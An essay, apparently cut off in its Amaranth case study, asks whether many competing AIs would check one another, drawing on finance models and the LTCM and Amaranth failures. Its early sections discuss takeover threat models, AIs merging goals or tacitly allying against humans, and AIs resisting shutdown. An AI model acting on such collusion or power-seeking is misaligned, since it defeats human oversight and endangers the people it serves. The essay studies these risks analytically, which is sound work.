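# Do Competing AI Agents Balance One Another or Fail Together? Evidence from Financial Markets

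## The claim that rival AIs keep one another in check

People who write about advanced AI often ask how many powerful systems the world will contain. The world would be unipolar if one AI dominated all others, and multipolar if many AIs of comparable strength, built or owned by different parties, competed and bargained. The multipolar-balance argument is that many competing AIs are safer than one because they check one another, so that if one errs or turns hostile, the others outvote it, outcompete it or fight it off.

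Nobody has tested whether rival AIs more capable than humans would keep one another in check. Financial markets offer a partial test, because automated trading programs run by banks and funds have competed for decades with real money at stake, and price records show what happened. The competing programs sometimes absorbed a failure and sometimes failed together.

The idea predates today's AI. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, an essay on the roboticist Hans Moravec's book of the same name, credits the book with an early version. The essay describes humans looking up at "a great diversity of mega minds" that compete under civil rules and hold one another accountable. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the novelist and astrophysicist David Brin (2024) proposes giving AIs separate identities, so that each is accountable for its own conduct, and then setting them against one another on our behalf,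 as people already do with lawyers. Brin (2026) adds that the types of AI must differ enough to check one another.

In January 2024, TIME asked Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, about a person who programs an AI to dominate. He answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good systems would take down the bad ones as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans already have access to very powerful weapons. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from history that those who want a single trusted system bear the burden of proof, because concentrated power produced some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI still draws mostly on thought experiments.

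The claim that rival AIs keep one another in check conflates three mechanisms, each of which can hold or fail separately. The first is cancellation, in which the errors of many agents point in different directions, so the group errs less than its members. The second is correction, in which rivals profit by correcting an agent's error. The third is resistance, in which the other agents stop one that tries to seize power. Markets give good evidence on cancellation and correction, since a price pools the judgments of everyone who trades and traders can profit from a wrong price. They give almost no evidence on resistance, because a trading firm can bankrupt a competitor but cannot disable or absorb all the others by force, and courts, regulators and exchanges can shut down any firm.

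### Ten draws at ten per cent

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, gives the simplest version of the cancellation argument. Suppose each new artificial general intelligence (AGI, defined in the paper as a strategic, power-seeking AI) has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AGI defeats all others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AGIs survives, the law of large numbers implies that about a tenth will be friendly, so humanity will have some powerful advocates. *The Polarity Problem* tentatively favors the large population. It adds that even if most AGIs are unfriendly, humans might keep some influence inside a coalition, as small states do.

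The law of large numbers assumes independent draws. If each of ten AGIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the outcome for all ten instead depends on one possible flaw in a common training method, there is a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, the same odds as with a single AGI. Partial dependence gives a result between these two. For example, if the ten share an outcome with probability 0.3 and otherwise draw independently, the chance of at least one aligned AGI is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 65%, or about 49%.

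One aligned system in ten may not be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves write of a "critical mass" of aligned systems. If that mass were three out of ten, independent draws would reach it only about 7% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten systems were aligned or misaligned together. Independence makes the outcome more predictable, which helps only if the predictable outcome is survivable.

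In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, doubts that rival AIs are independent of one another. He writes that humans vary enormously, whereas AI developers broadly share training and alignment techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way". Every system may also derive from a handful of base models because of cost.

A standard result in statistics turns this doubt into a number. Let each of N agents make an error with mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the sum is the total of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

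(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The left-hand term shrinks towards nothing as agents join. The right-hand term stays where it is however many there are. Since the average of fully independent agents has variance σ² divided by their number, one can ask how many independent agents would do as well as the correlated group. That is the effective number of independent agents:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
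|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hundred agents whose errors correlate at 0.3 are thus equivalent to about 3.3 independent agents, and adding nine hundred more like them barely changes that number. Adding a handful of agents with unrelated errors, properly weighted, would help far more. The formula also assumes that errors average zero, so it overstates the benefit of averaging when all the agents share a bias, which averaging does not remove. Researchers have found substantial correlation between the errors of different language models, so this is a practical concern.

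Misaligned goals can cancel as well as mistakes. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults k AIs, each with its own utility function, a score for every action the user might take in every state of the world. They assume that some blend of the AIs' scores comes close to the user's own:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and state y

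Here Uᵢ is the score of the i-th AI and u is the user's, the weights wᵢ are non-negative, c is a constant and ε is the permitted gap. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each with a goal that combines good treatment with a bias towards one company's drugs. No single AI is trustworthy, but a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so the biases sum to zero and the simple average of the AIs' goals is the doctor's goal. The assumption would fail if all the companies gained from prescribing more drugs of any kind, because no weighting would remove that shared bias.

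An experiment in the paper tested how easily a good blend turns up. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for the human, then under 100 rephrasings of that prompt, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best blend matched the "human" substantially better than the best single AI did. This is weaker support than it seems, because rephrasings of a prompt scatter around the original by construction. The paper's comparison with real answers to opinion polls is stronger evidence. Across a wide range of questions, a blend of language models came closer to human respondents than any one model did.

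### Resistance to a seizure of power

Whether a rival can resist an attack depends mainly on timing. In the basic model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first AGI wins outright if its attack takes less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. In their worked example, if the rival is expected to trail by months while attacks and defences take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. With an average lag of 15 units of time, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the chance drops to about 0.3%. More rivals make a standoff more likely, because an attacker must beat all of them, has to divide its resources, and cannot be sure that nobody is ahead of it.

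Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, argues that blocking a takeover usually takes less time than carrying one out. This is plausible, but Wu also defines multi-AI competition as a situation in which no AI can destroy or control another, which assumes much of what Wu needs to show. Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* compares the balance among superintelligences to nuclear deterrence. A superintelligence that expects the others to destroy it if it tries to dominate will hold back, even if none of them cares about humans. The same threat gives each one a motive to stay hidden, and humans could hardly rely on the balance if they didn't know how many rivals there were.

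The blogger Beren Millidge argues that a rogue AI can be contained if enough of the other AIs are aligned and attack has no great advantage over defence. He adds that in a world with many AIs, one botched early AI does not decide the outcome, so its makers can learn from it and try again. But he worries that competition erodes alignment, because an AI that spends effort on human welfare has less left for growth than one that does not. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humans could also die as bystanders in long wars between AIs.

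### Cheap coordination among AIs

The main rival view accepts that there may be many AIs but denies that humans would benefit. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, starts from a passage by the economist Robin Hanson, who compares humans in an age of superior machines to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to offer and mostly need the inhabitants to respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, Hanson argues, humans can live well. Dai answers that AIs may not need such law. Two AIs could combine their utility functions and act as a single agent, leaving no conflicts between them for the law to settle. Humans cannot rewrite their goals that way, so they would be excluded from the agreement.

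Dai draws another conclusion, which poses a problem for safety research. An AI that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not. If merging gives a large competitive advantage, controllable AIs would lack that advantage.

Rival AIs may stop checking one another even without merging. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes AIs with conflicting goals that join forces without discussing it, because each can work out that the others would do the same. It compares them to two suspects who have agreed to claim they were in a café and who, if they know each other well enough, will invent matching details in separate rooms. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) argues that the checks in the US constitution work only because politicians have limited ability to collude. The same post offers a more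 hopeful analogy with cats, which get food and often medical care from humans, even though humans coordinate far better than cats do.

It is hard to say how soon this objection will apply. Coordination is a matter of degree, and today's AI systems cannot merge their goals at will, although simple trading algorithms in simulations have learned to compete less aggressively without communicating. Humans may even benefit from rivalry among AIs that have not formed a pact. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining in which AIs compete for humans who can work with only one of them, and this competition raises the humans' share. But the paper also identifies a way for humans to lose without any conspiracy. When several AIs all care somewhat about humans, looking after humans is a public good, and each AI prefers that another provide it.

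### Correction in markets

The AIs Dai describes act as one because they agree to, but agents can also do so by accident when they share information, methods or lenders. Market history offers the most evidence about accidental coordination, and it also shows what agents need in order to correct one another.

Collina and colleagues formally model how competition among AI providers can correct for misalignment. A user tries every AI and then deals only with the one that serves her best, so each provider gains by being a little more useful than its rivals. In equilibrium, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, provided that some blend of the providers' goals approximates hers. The proof assumes that she can measure how well each AI serves her and that the providers stick to the behaviour she tested. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026)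 doubts that AI deployment meets conditions of this kind, because interactions are often anonymous and an operator can retrain a system or relaunch it behind a shell that hides who is responsible. The paper warns that "decentralization alone guarantees nothing", although it also regards a single aligned AI as a single point of failure.

In markets, arbitrageurs correct mispriced assets by trading them for profit, which pushes prices back towards the assets' value. If a share worth $100 trades at $90, an arbitrageur buys it and waits for the price to rise. If it trades at $110, the arbitrageur can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it at $110, and hoping to buy it back at $100 before returning it to the lender. A buyer can lose only the purchase price, but a short seller's loss has no upper limit because the price can keep climbing.

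Either trade needs someone on the other side. Often that is a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the small gap between the two prices. Market makers supply much of a market's liquidity, which is the amount people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. They have no general duty to fill every order, and when they withdraw, even a modest order can move the price a long way.

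Arbitrageurs usually trade with borrowed money because the mispricings they exploit are small. Leverage is the value of a trader's assets divided by its own capital. A fund with $10 million of its own and $90 million of loans holds $100 million of assets at a leverage of 10. If those assets fall by 5%, the fund loses $5 million, half its capital, and its leverage rises to 19 even though it has bought nothing. The lender or the exchange may then issue a margin call, a demand for more collateral. A fund without spare cash must sell assets it believes are underpriced, which pushes their prices further below value instead of correcting them.

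## How separate traders come to sell together

The economist Milton Friedman made the classic argument that speculation steadies prices. In a 1953 essay he wrote that calling speculation destabilising is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". Speculators trade to profit from changes in price. They make money by buying low and selling high, which narrows price swings. To widen the swings, they would have to buy high and sell low, and nobody can afford to do that for long. Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) presents this as survival of the fittest, in which losses remove the traders who destabilise prices. People who hope that rival AIs will outcompete one that goes wrong are relying on the same kind of selection.

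Friedman had floating currencies in mind. Tavlas (2023) points out in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969* that he offered no empirical evidence. Friedman expected exchange rates to overshoot repeatedly before they settled, and he also described a case in which speculation does destabilise. If a government fixes its exchange rate and changes it only under heavy pressure, everyone can see which way the rate will move if it moves at all. A speculator who bets on a devaluation that never comes loses little more than some interest, so losses do little to weed out bad bets.

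Even where the penalty is real, profitable speculation can still destabilize prices. Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* models an economy in which shocks to money supply growth persist. Speculators buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, which makes exchange rates more volatile. When the shocks are temporary, speculators buy currencies that are briefly weak and steady them, as Friedman claimed. John Maynard Keynes had raised a different objection years before Friedman wrote. He observed that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you expect the market to price it at 20 in three months. Traders who think this way spend their effort predicting one another.

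Those objections concern traders who don't want to correct prices. In a more troubling group of models, traders want to correct prices but still end up selling at the worst moment. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, sort the obstacles these traders face into risk, short-selling costs, borrowing limits and limits on their own capital.

### Investors who withdraw after losses

Most arbitrageurs manage other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, model an asset whose true value is 1, which arbitrageurs know and their investors do not. At date 1, pessimistic traders push the price below 1. At date 2, their pessimism either vanishes or deepens. At date 3, the price is certain to return to 1, so an arbitrageur who buys below 1 and holds until then cannot lose. But investors see only returns, so they judge an arbitrageur's skill by past performance.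 The parameter *a* measures how strongly they react. If *a* is 1, an arbitrageur who loses money receives no new money but keeps what is left. If *a* is above 1, investors also withdraw money.

In the paper's example, pessimism lowers demand by 0.3 at date 1 and, if it deepens, by 0.4 at date 2. The arbitrageurs have 0.2 to invest, and a is 1.2. If they invest everything at date 1, the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. If pessimism then deepens, the price is 0.6 plus their remaining funds, which depend on how far the price has fallen. Solving for both gives a price of 0.764 and funds of 0.164. The arbitrageurs now hold about 4% fewer units of the asset than at date 1, although it is much cheaper and certain to recover.

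At that value of a, withdrawals lower the price at date 2 by less than 0.01. The price would be 0.771 if investors neither replaced the losses nor withdrew anything, and 0.80 if someone topped the arbitrageurs' funds up to 0.2. But the effect of withdrawals grows quickly as investors become more nervous. With a at 2, the same equations give a price of 0.72. With a at 3, investors withdraw everything and the price is 0.60, the same as it would be without arbitrageurs.

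This is a direct reply to Friedman. Shleifer and Vishny accept that arbitrageurs, on average, make money and push prices towards value. But arbitrageurs lose money and do least to steady the market when prices are furthest from value, and selection on average profits would never remove them because they are still profitable overall.

When arbitrageurs hold back some cash, prices fall less if pessimism deepens, but ordinary mispricing is larger. In the example, they invest everything only if the chance that pessimism deepens is below 35%. At 50%, they keep some cash, so the price is lower at date 1 (0.874 instead of 0.9) but higher at date 2 if pessimism deepens (0.777 instead of 0.764).

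The result also depends on the absence of new buyers. Shleifer and Vishny concede that enough arbitrageurs with their own money would undo the effect by buying as the price fell. They doubt that enough exist after a very large shock, because arbitrage is specialised and outsiders lack the experience to step in. Some hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions) lock investors' money in for one to three years, but such terms are uncommon because they also trap investors with bad managers.

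### Trades that others have already made

*Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (Stein, 2009) considers arbitrageurs who, unlike Shleifer and Vishny's, don't know what the asset is worth and can't know how many others are entering the same trade. The result is crowding, in which many traders hold similar positions, often without knowing it.

In some strategies, traders can see how much profit is left. If two classes of share in one company carry identical rights but trade at different prices, the gap between the prices is the remaining profit. As more arbitrageurs enter, the gap narrows and they stop. Momentum traders buy shares that have recently risen, because markets often react slowly to news. They can't see how much profit is left, since a further rise could mean either that the news was better than expected or that other momentum traders had already bought.

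Suppose good news raises a share's value from 100 to 110, but slow investors have so far moved the price only to 104. Each momentum trader then buys enough to add 0.6 to the price, which would bring it to 110 if there were ten of them. With five, the price stops at 107, and with 20 it reaches 116, as far above the share's value as it was below before they traded. Traders who knew the value would stop buying at 110, however many of them there were.

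Everyone in this example may be rational, and more competitors do not always mean better correction. Stein showed in an earlier paper that new speculators can make prices less informative for those already in the market. Prices can become less stable overall, even when every trader makes the best possible use of the available information.

Crowding would shrink if traders could see one another's total positions, but funds guard their methods because competitors would copy a profitable strategy. Stein (2009) describes a second problem, which disclosure alone would not solve. An arbitrageur deciding how much to borrow considers its own risk but not the harm its forced sales would do to others who hold the same assets. Each may therefore borrow more than they would collectively want, and Stein suggests that capital regulation could sometimes help.

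### Lenders who raise margins

A trader who borrows to buy a security must pay part of the price, called the margin, from its own capital. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, study what happens when lenders change the margin as prices move. In their model, customers who want to sell arrive before customers who want to buy, and speculators with limited capital buy from the sellers and hold the security until the buyers arrive. Lenders set each margin to cover the possible loss in all but about 1% of cases. The model also assumes that large changes in an asset's value make further large changes more likely.

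How margins respond to a falling price depends on what lenders know. A lender who knows the asset's value can see that a price below it will probably recover, and so asks for less margin on a purchase as the price falls, which steadies the market. A lender who sees only prices cannot tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news, so it treats the fall as a sign of greater risk and asks for more margin just when speculators need to borrow. Brunnermeier and Pedersen consider the second case more realistic because lenders mostly estimate risk from past price movements. They note that the margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 in October 1987.

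Two feedback loops can follow a loss of capital. In the loss spiral, a falling price costs speculators money on what they already hold, so they sell and the price falls further. In the margin spiral, a falling price raises margins, so the same capital supports a smaller position even for a speculator who has lost nothing. The paper expresses the effect on the price of losing one dollar of capital as a series:

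1/(k − l) = 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …

Here 1/k is the effect without any feedback, and l combines the speculators' earlier holdings with the rise in margins as the price drops. Each further term is one more round of feedback and equals l/k times the term before it. The two spirals therefore do more harm together than separately. If earlier holdings alone made l/k equal to 0.4, the loss spiral would multiply the original effect by 1.67. If margins alone made it 0.3, the margin spiral would multiply the effect by 1.43. With both, l/k is 0.7 and the multiplier is 3.33.

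Neither spiral starts while speculators have ample capital, because they can absorb whatever customers want to sell, which keeps the asset's price at its value. The loss spiral can start only if speculators already hold a large position in what customers are selling, and it can happen even when lenders are well informed. The margin spiral can start only if lenders cannot see the asset's value and think temporary shortages of buyers are rare.

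### A deleveraging cascade, round by round

A loss spiral is easiest to follow with a fixed cap on leverage. A fund with assets of 80, equity of 10 and a leverage cap of 8 is exactly at its limit. If the price of its assets falls by 2%, its assets drop to 78.4 and its equity to 8.4, which raises its leverage to 9.3. The cap now allows assets of only 8 × 8.4 = 67.2, so the fund must sell 11.2. This is forced deleveraging, the sale of assets because a borrowing or risk limit requires it, whatever the price.

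The same steps give a general formula. Write A for assets, E for equity, L for the cap and f for the fall in price. The fall leaves the fund with A − fA. Its permitted assets are L(E − fA), which equals A − LfA because A = LE at the cap. The fund must sell the difference:

sale = (L − 1) × f × A

In the example this is 7 × 0.02 × 80 = 11.2, so a 2% fall forces the fund to sell 14% of its portfolio.

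Now suppose n such funds hold the same asset, and every 100 they sell in total lowers the price by 1%. The price impact, or the fractional fall in price per unit sold, is then κ = 0.01/100 = 0.0001. Ten funds sell 112 in total, which lowers the price by 1.12%. Each has 67.2 of assets left and must sell another 7 × 0.0112 × 67.2 ≈ 5.3, about half its first sale. Twenty-five funds sell 280 in total, which lowers the price by 2.8%. Each must then sell about 13.2, more than its first sale.

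The ratio of one round's sale to the sale before it is the loop gain. If each of n funds sells an amount s, the price falls by κns. By the formula above, that fall forces each fund to sell (L − 1) × κns × A, where A now stands for the assets it has left. Dividing by s gives:

loop gain = κ × n × A × (L − 1)

In a deleveraging cascade, forced sales lower prices, which forces further sales. A gain above 1 means that the next round of sales is larger than the last. After the first round, the gain is 0.47 with ten funds and 1.18 with 25, and it passes 1 at 22 funds.

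The gain does not stay constant, because each round leaves the funds with fewer assets to sell.

| Round | Sale per fund, 10 funds | Gain after the sale | Sale per fund, 25 funds | Gain after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 0.47 | 11.2 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.43 | 13.2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.41 | 12.0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 8.1 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 4.1 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 0.39 |
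| All rounds | 20.3 | | 51.5 | |

With ten funds, the forced sales shrink from the start. The price falls 4.0% in total, and each fund keeps 7.1 of its 10 in equity. With 25 funds, the sales peak in the second round before declining, and the price falls 14% in total, leaving each fund with 2.6 of equity. Without forced sales, the original 2% fall would have cost each fund only 1.6.

Shrinking positions do not always stop a cascade in time. With 112 funds, the first round of sales would lower the price by 12.5%, which at a leverage of 8 would wipe out every fund's equity at once.

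Adding traders does not always increase the danger, because the gain depends on n × A, the total that the funds hold in the same asset. Splitting a fixed total among 25 funds instead of ten doesn't change the gain if they all hold that asset. If each of the 25 held an unrelated asset, the gain for each would be under 0.05. The number of funds by itself therefore neither causes nor prevents a cascade, much as adding agents with correlated errors barely raises their effective number. But the formula for effective number takes the correlation as given, whereas funds can choose the same asset for independent reasons and become correlated only when losses begin.

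Leverage has the strongest effect because it raises both the size of each fund's portfolio and the share of it that the fund must sell after a given fall in price. For a fund with fixed equity, the initial gain is proportional to L × (L − 1). If the 25 funds had a leverage cap of 4 and assets of 40 each, the gain after the first round would be 0.28 instead of 1.18.

Starting with leverage well below the cap also helps. A fund with equity of 10 and assets of 60 could absorb a fall of almost 4.8% before its leverage reached the cap of 8. It would therefore get through the ten-fund cascade without having to sell, but the larger fall in the 25-fund cascade would force it to sell too.

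The example assumes that the funds are identical, that each round's sales go through before the price reacts, and that κ never changes. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009) studies a market with fewer of these restrictions and finds the same loop. Its funds buy assets they consider cheap, and banks cap their leverage. Each cap, taken alone, makes a bank safer, but the caps lead funds to sell into a falling market, sometimes all at once. Caps that tighten when volatility rises, which many would consider more sophisticated, make extreme price moves worse because they permit more leverage in calm periods and cut it faster in volatile ones. If the lender in the example responded to the 2% fall by lowering the cap from 8 to 7, each fund's first sale would be 19.6 instead of 11.2.

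The same paper poses a problem for Friedman's view of selection. In good times, funds with more leverage earn more, so investors move their money to them. Competition therefore rewards leverage, which makes a cascade possible, and the losses come only later, when they also fall on others.

In the market simulated in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026), leverage seems to be dangerous mainly when little else holds prices near value. The paper measures extreme price moves with a tail exponent, which is lower when extremes are more common. With the weaker of two anchors to value, the exponent fell from 6.5 to 2.3 as leverage rose. With the stronger anchor, it fell only slightly at first, from 8.4 to 7.6, then dropped sharply to 1.7 at the highest leverage. Under a full anchor, even a large burst of outside selling disturbed the market only while the selling lasted. The anchor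 acts like a low κ in the example, because it brings in buyers when the price drops.

### Market makers who step back together

Buyers can also become scarce even when nobody has borrowed heavily or crowded into a trade. Market makers limit how much they can lose, and their potential loss on a given position grows with volatility, the typical size of price moves. When volatility rises, each market maker has its own reason to trade less.

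Suppose ten market makers each accept a loss above $1 million on no more than one day in a hundred. If prices follow a bell curve with a typical daily move of 1%, the loss on such a day is at least 2.33% of the position, so each can hold up to $43 million of the asset. If the typical move rises to 3%, the limit drops to about $14.3 million. Together, the ten could buy about $430 million from sellers before the rise, but only $143 million after it. This can happen even if none of them has lost money, held the asset or copied another's program. The total would fall by two thirds even if their limits differed tenfold in size, because they all calculate their limits from the same price history.

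In a similar example from Brunnermeier and Pedersen, speculators start with no holdings. An asset's value falls from 130 to 120, and customers want to sell 30 shares. Lenders who see only prices set the margin per share at roughly 2.326 × (10 + 0.3 × the size of the latest price move). At a price of 120, the margin is about 30 per share, so the speculators' capital of 900 just covers the margin on all 30 shares and the price can stay at 120.

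A second outcome, at a price of about 94, is also stable. The larger price move raises the margin, so speculators can finance fewer shares, and the lack of buyers keeps the price down. If the speculators lose 150 of their capital elsewhere, they can finance only about 25 shares at a price of 120. The good outcome is then impossible, leaving only a highly illiquid one. At some level of capital between 900 and 750, a tiny further loss makes the price jump downwards.

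The withdrawal can also spread to assets about which there is no news. A speculator short of capital puts it where the expected profit per dollar of margin is highest, so this ratio evens out across everything the speculator trades. Brunnermeier and Pedersen write the result as:

gap between price and value = margin × (φ − 1)

Here φ is what an extra dollar of capital is worth to the speculator. It is the same for every asset and equals 1 when capital is plentiful. When capital runs short, φ rises and all the gaps open together, with the widest gaps in the assets with the highest margins. The paper cites consistent evidence from the New York Stock Exchange, where liquidity moved together more closely among stocks handled by the same market-making firm than among other stocks. This pattern was stronger when the firm had less capital.

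When market makers withdraw, selling that would otherwise have died out can become a cascade. If κ triples because market makers can absorb only a third as much, the loop gain for the ten leveraged funds rises from 0.47 to 1.41. In either case, it would help to have a buyer who responds to something other than recent volatility, such as an investor with no borrowed money and an independent estimate of value.

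### What the record of a crash should show

These mechanisms can operate together, and all of them predict that prices overshoot and then recover at least partly once the forced selling ends or buyers return. *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) plots such a price path from an earlier model by Brunnermeier and Pedersen. A rebound alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the mechanisms, which differ in who sells, what those traders held beforehand and the order of events.

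| Mechanism | What must be in place beforehand | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Investors withdraw after losses | Fully invested arbitrageurs whose investors can leave | Withdrawals follow losses, while funds with locked-in money hold on or buy |
| Crowding | Many traders in a strategy without an anchor, unable to see one another's positions | Heavy losses at funds with similar holdings, with little news and little movement in the wider market |
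| Deleveraging cascade | Funds close to their leverage limits in the same assets | Sales in successive rounds, each after a fall in price, with the most leveraged funds selling first |
| Market makers step back | Risk limits that respond to the same volatility | Offers to trade vanish before any large sale by market makers, even in assets that nobody had crowded into |

The speed of a sell-off also helps identify its cause. Investors usually need days or months to withdraw their money, while a program can cancel its offers in a fraction of a second. Margin calls fall in between, although an exchange that sells customers' collateral automatically can go through many rounds of selling in minutes. Crowding has no typical speed, because it determines who is exposed and something else has to start the selling.

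The remedies differ too. Fresh capital should stop a cascade or replace money that investors have withdrawn, and a buyer who knows the asset's value should be able to profit from providing that capital. A pause in trading should help most when market makers have stepped back out of uncertainty, and least when funds must still sell to pay what they owe. Bad news about the asset could also explain any fall, and probably does if the price stays down long after the forced sellers have finished.

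## Failures that rivals absorbed and one they could not: LTCM, Amaranth and Knight Capital

The cascade model implies that a failing trader does the most harm when others hold the same assets and have little capital to spare. Two American hedge fund failures come close to testing this. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost about $4.6 billion in 1998, and its competitors absorbed the failure only after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought 14 of them together. Amaranth Advisors lost about $6.6 billion in 2006, but rivals took over its positions within days and other markets hardly moved. The broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 because of a fault in a trading program, so its failure is the closest of the three to an AI going wrong.

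### LTCM and its imitators

LTCM specialised in convergence trades. Its traders looked for two securities with nearly the same promised payments but different prices, bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one short and waited for the gap to close. For example, a newly issued US Treasury bond usually costs slightly more than one issued a few months earlier because it is easier to resell, and that premium fades as the bond ages. A general change in interest rates moves both prices similarly, so the trade looks safe.

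The gaps were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily. It began 1998 with about $4.8 billion of equity, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long Term Capital Management*, and in August it held assets of about $125 billion, 26 times as much. At that leverage, a 1% loss on the assets wipes out about a quarter of the equity. A fund that must keep its leverage at that level then has to sell about a quarter of its portfolio.

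That August, Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and frightened investors around the world moved into the securities that were easiest to resell. LTCM had sold many of those securities short, so the price gaps it had bet would narrow widened in many markets at once. It lost more than 90% of its capital, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office.

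A wider gap should attract arbitrageurs, but many of the firms that understood these trades already held them. Some had copied LTCM, and others had reached the same trades on their own. *Amaranth Lessons Thus Far* (Till, 2008) describes LTCM's positions as highly correlated with, or identical to, the core positions of large, leveraged banks. The most likely buyers were therefore losing money when LTCM needed them to buy, and a hurried sale by LTCM would have increased their losses. According to the auditors, the Federal Reserve concluded that rapid sales of LTCM's positions, and of related positions at other firms, might seriously threaten already unsettled markets.

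In September the New York Fed brought together LTCM's main creditors, and 14 banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. The Fed contributed no money. At a later House hearing, committee chairman James Leach called the rescue "an extraordinary intervention". Many of the 14 competed with LTCM as well as lending to it, so rivals did contain the failure. But each, acting alone, had a reason to end its dealings with LTCM before the others did and leave them with the losses.

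LTCM also received one private bid on the day of the rescue. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG offered $250 million for the fund and a further $3.75 billion of capital, but the offer lapsed within hours. A rich outsider might therefore have ended the episode without the consortium. Because the rescue worked, nobody saw what a forced sale would have done, so the claim that it would have caused a cascade depends on the judgment of officials who had seen LTCM's books.

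No one had stopped LTCM from becoming so fragile, either. In *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the fund's investors, creditors and counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades) "did not provide an effective check" on it, and that some of them had the same weaknesses in managing risk that had let LTCM borrow so much.

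### Amaranth's rivals before its collapse

Amaranth began in 2000 with a mix of strategies, but a successful energy trader, Brian Hunter, came to dominate it. Energy's share of the fund's risk rose from 20% in the second quarter of 2005 to 56% a year later, according to *Amaranth Follow-up*, a memo by two Federal Reserve staff members (White and Lynch, 2007). Most of that energy risk was a bet on natural gas futures, contracts to buy or sell gas in a given month at a price agreed today. Gas for winter delivery usually costs more because people burn more for heating. Amaranth bought winter contracts and sold summer ones, which would pay off if the spread, the difference between their prices, widened.

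*Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, analysed millions of trades from the two main exchanges. It found that Amaranth at times held 40% of all outstanding winter contracts on the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX). In some single months Amaranth held about 100,000 contracts, so a one-cent price change would gain or lose it $10 million.

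Other traders told the investigators that spreads in the spring and summer of 2006 were "clearly out-of-whack", since the country had plenty of gas in storage. MotherRock, a $300 million hedge fund run by a former chairman of NYMEX, sold winter gas and bought summer gas, betting that the spreads would narrow. On 31 July, Amaranth accounted for about two thirds of NYMEX trading in the contracts for March and April 2007, and the spread between them jumped by 72 cents. MotherRock could not meet its margin call and soon closed. The spread then fell as MotherRock had expected, from nearly $2.50 at its July peak to below 60 cents by late September.

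MotherRock's fate resembles that of the arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model, except that Amaranth, the trader in error, was itself pushing the price. Smaller firms saw the danger and stayed away. One trader said that opposing Amaranth meant "months and months of pain" before any reward. The spread stayed wide for most of a summer, even though rivals could see a large mistake and stood to profit from correcting it. The subcommittee's minority staff were less certain that Amaranth had caused the high spreads. They thought that it had sometimes followed the market, and that the later fall in spreads might partly reflect a hurricane season that ended without a major storm.

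Officials also failed to restrain Amaranth at first. In August NYMEX ordered it to reduce its positions in contracts close to expiry. Amaranth complied, then rebuilt the same positions on the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), an electronic market that had no such limits and whose records NYMEX could not routinely see.

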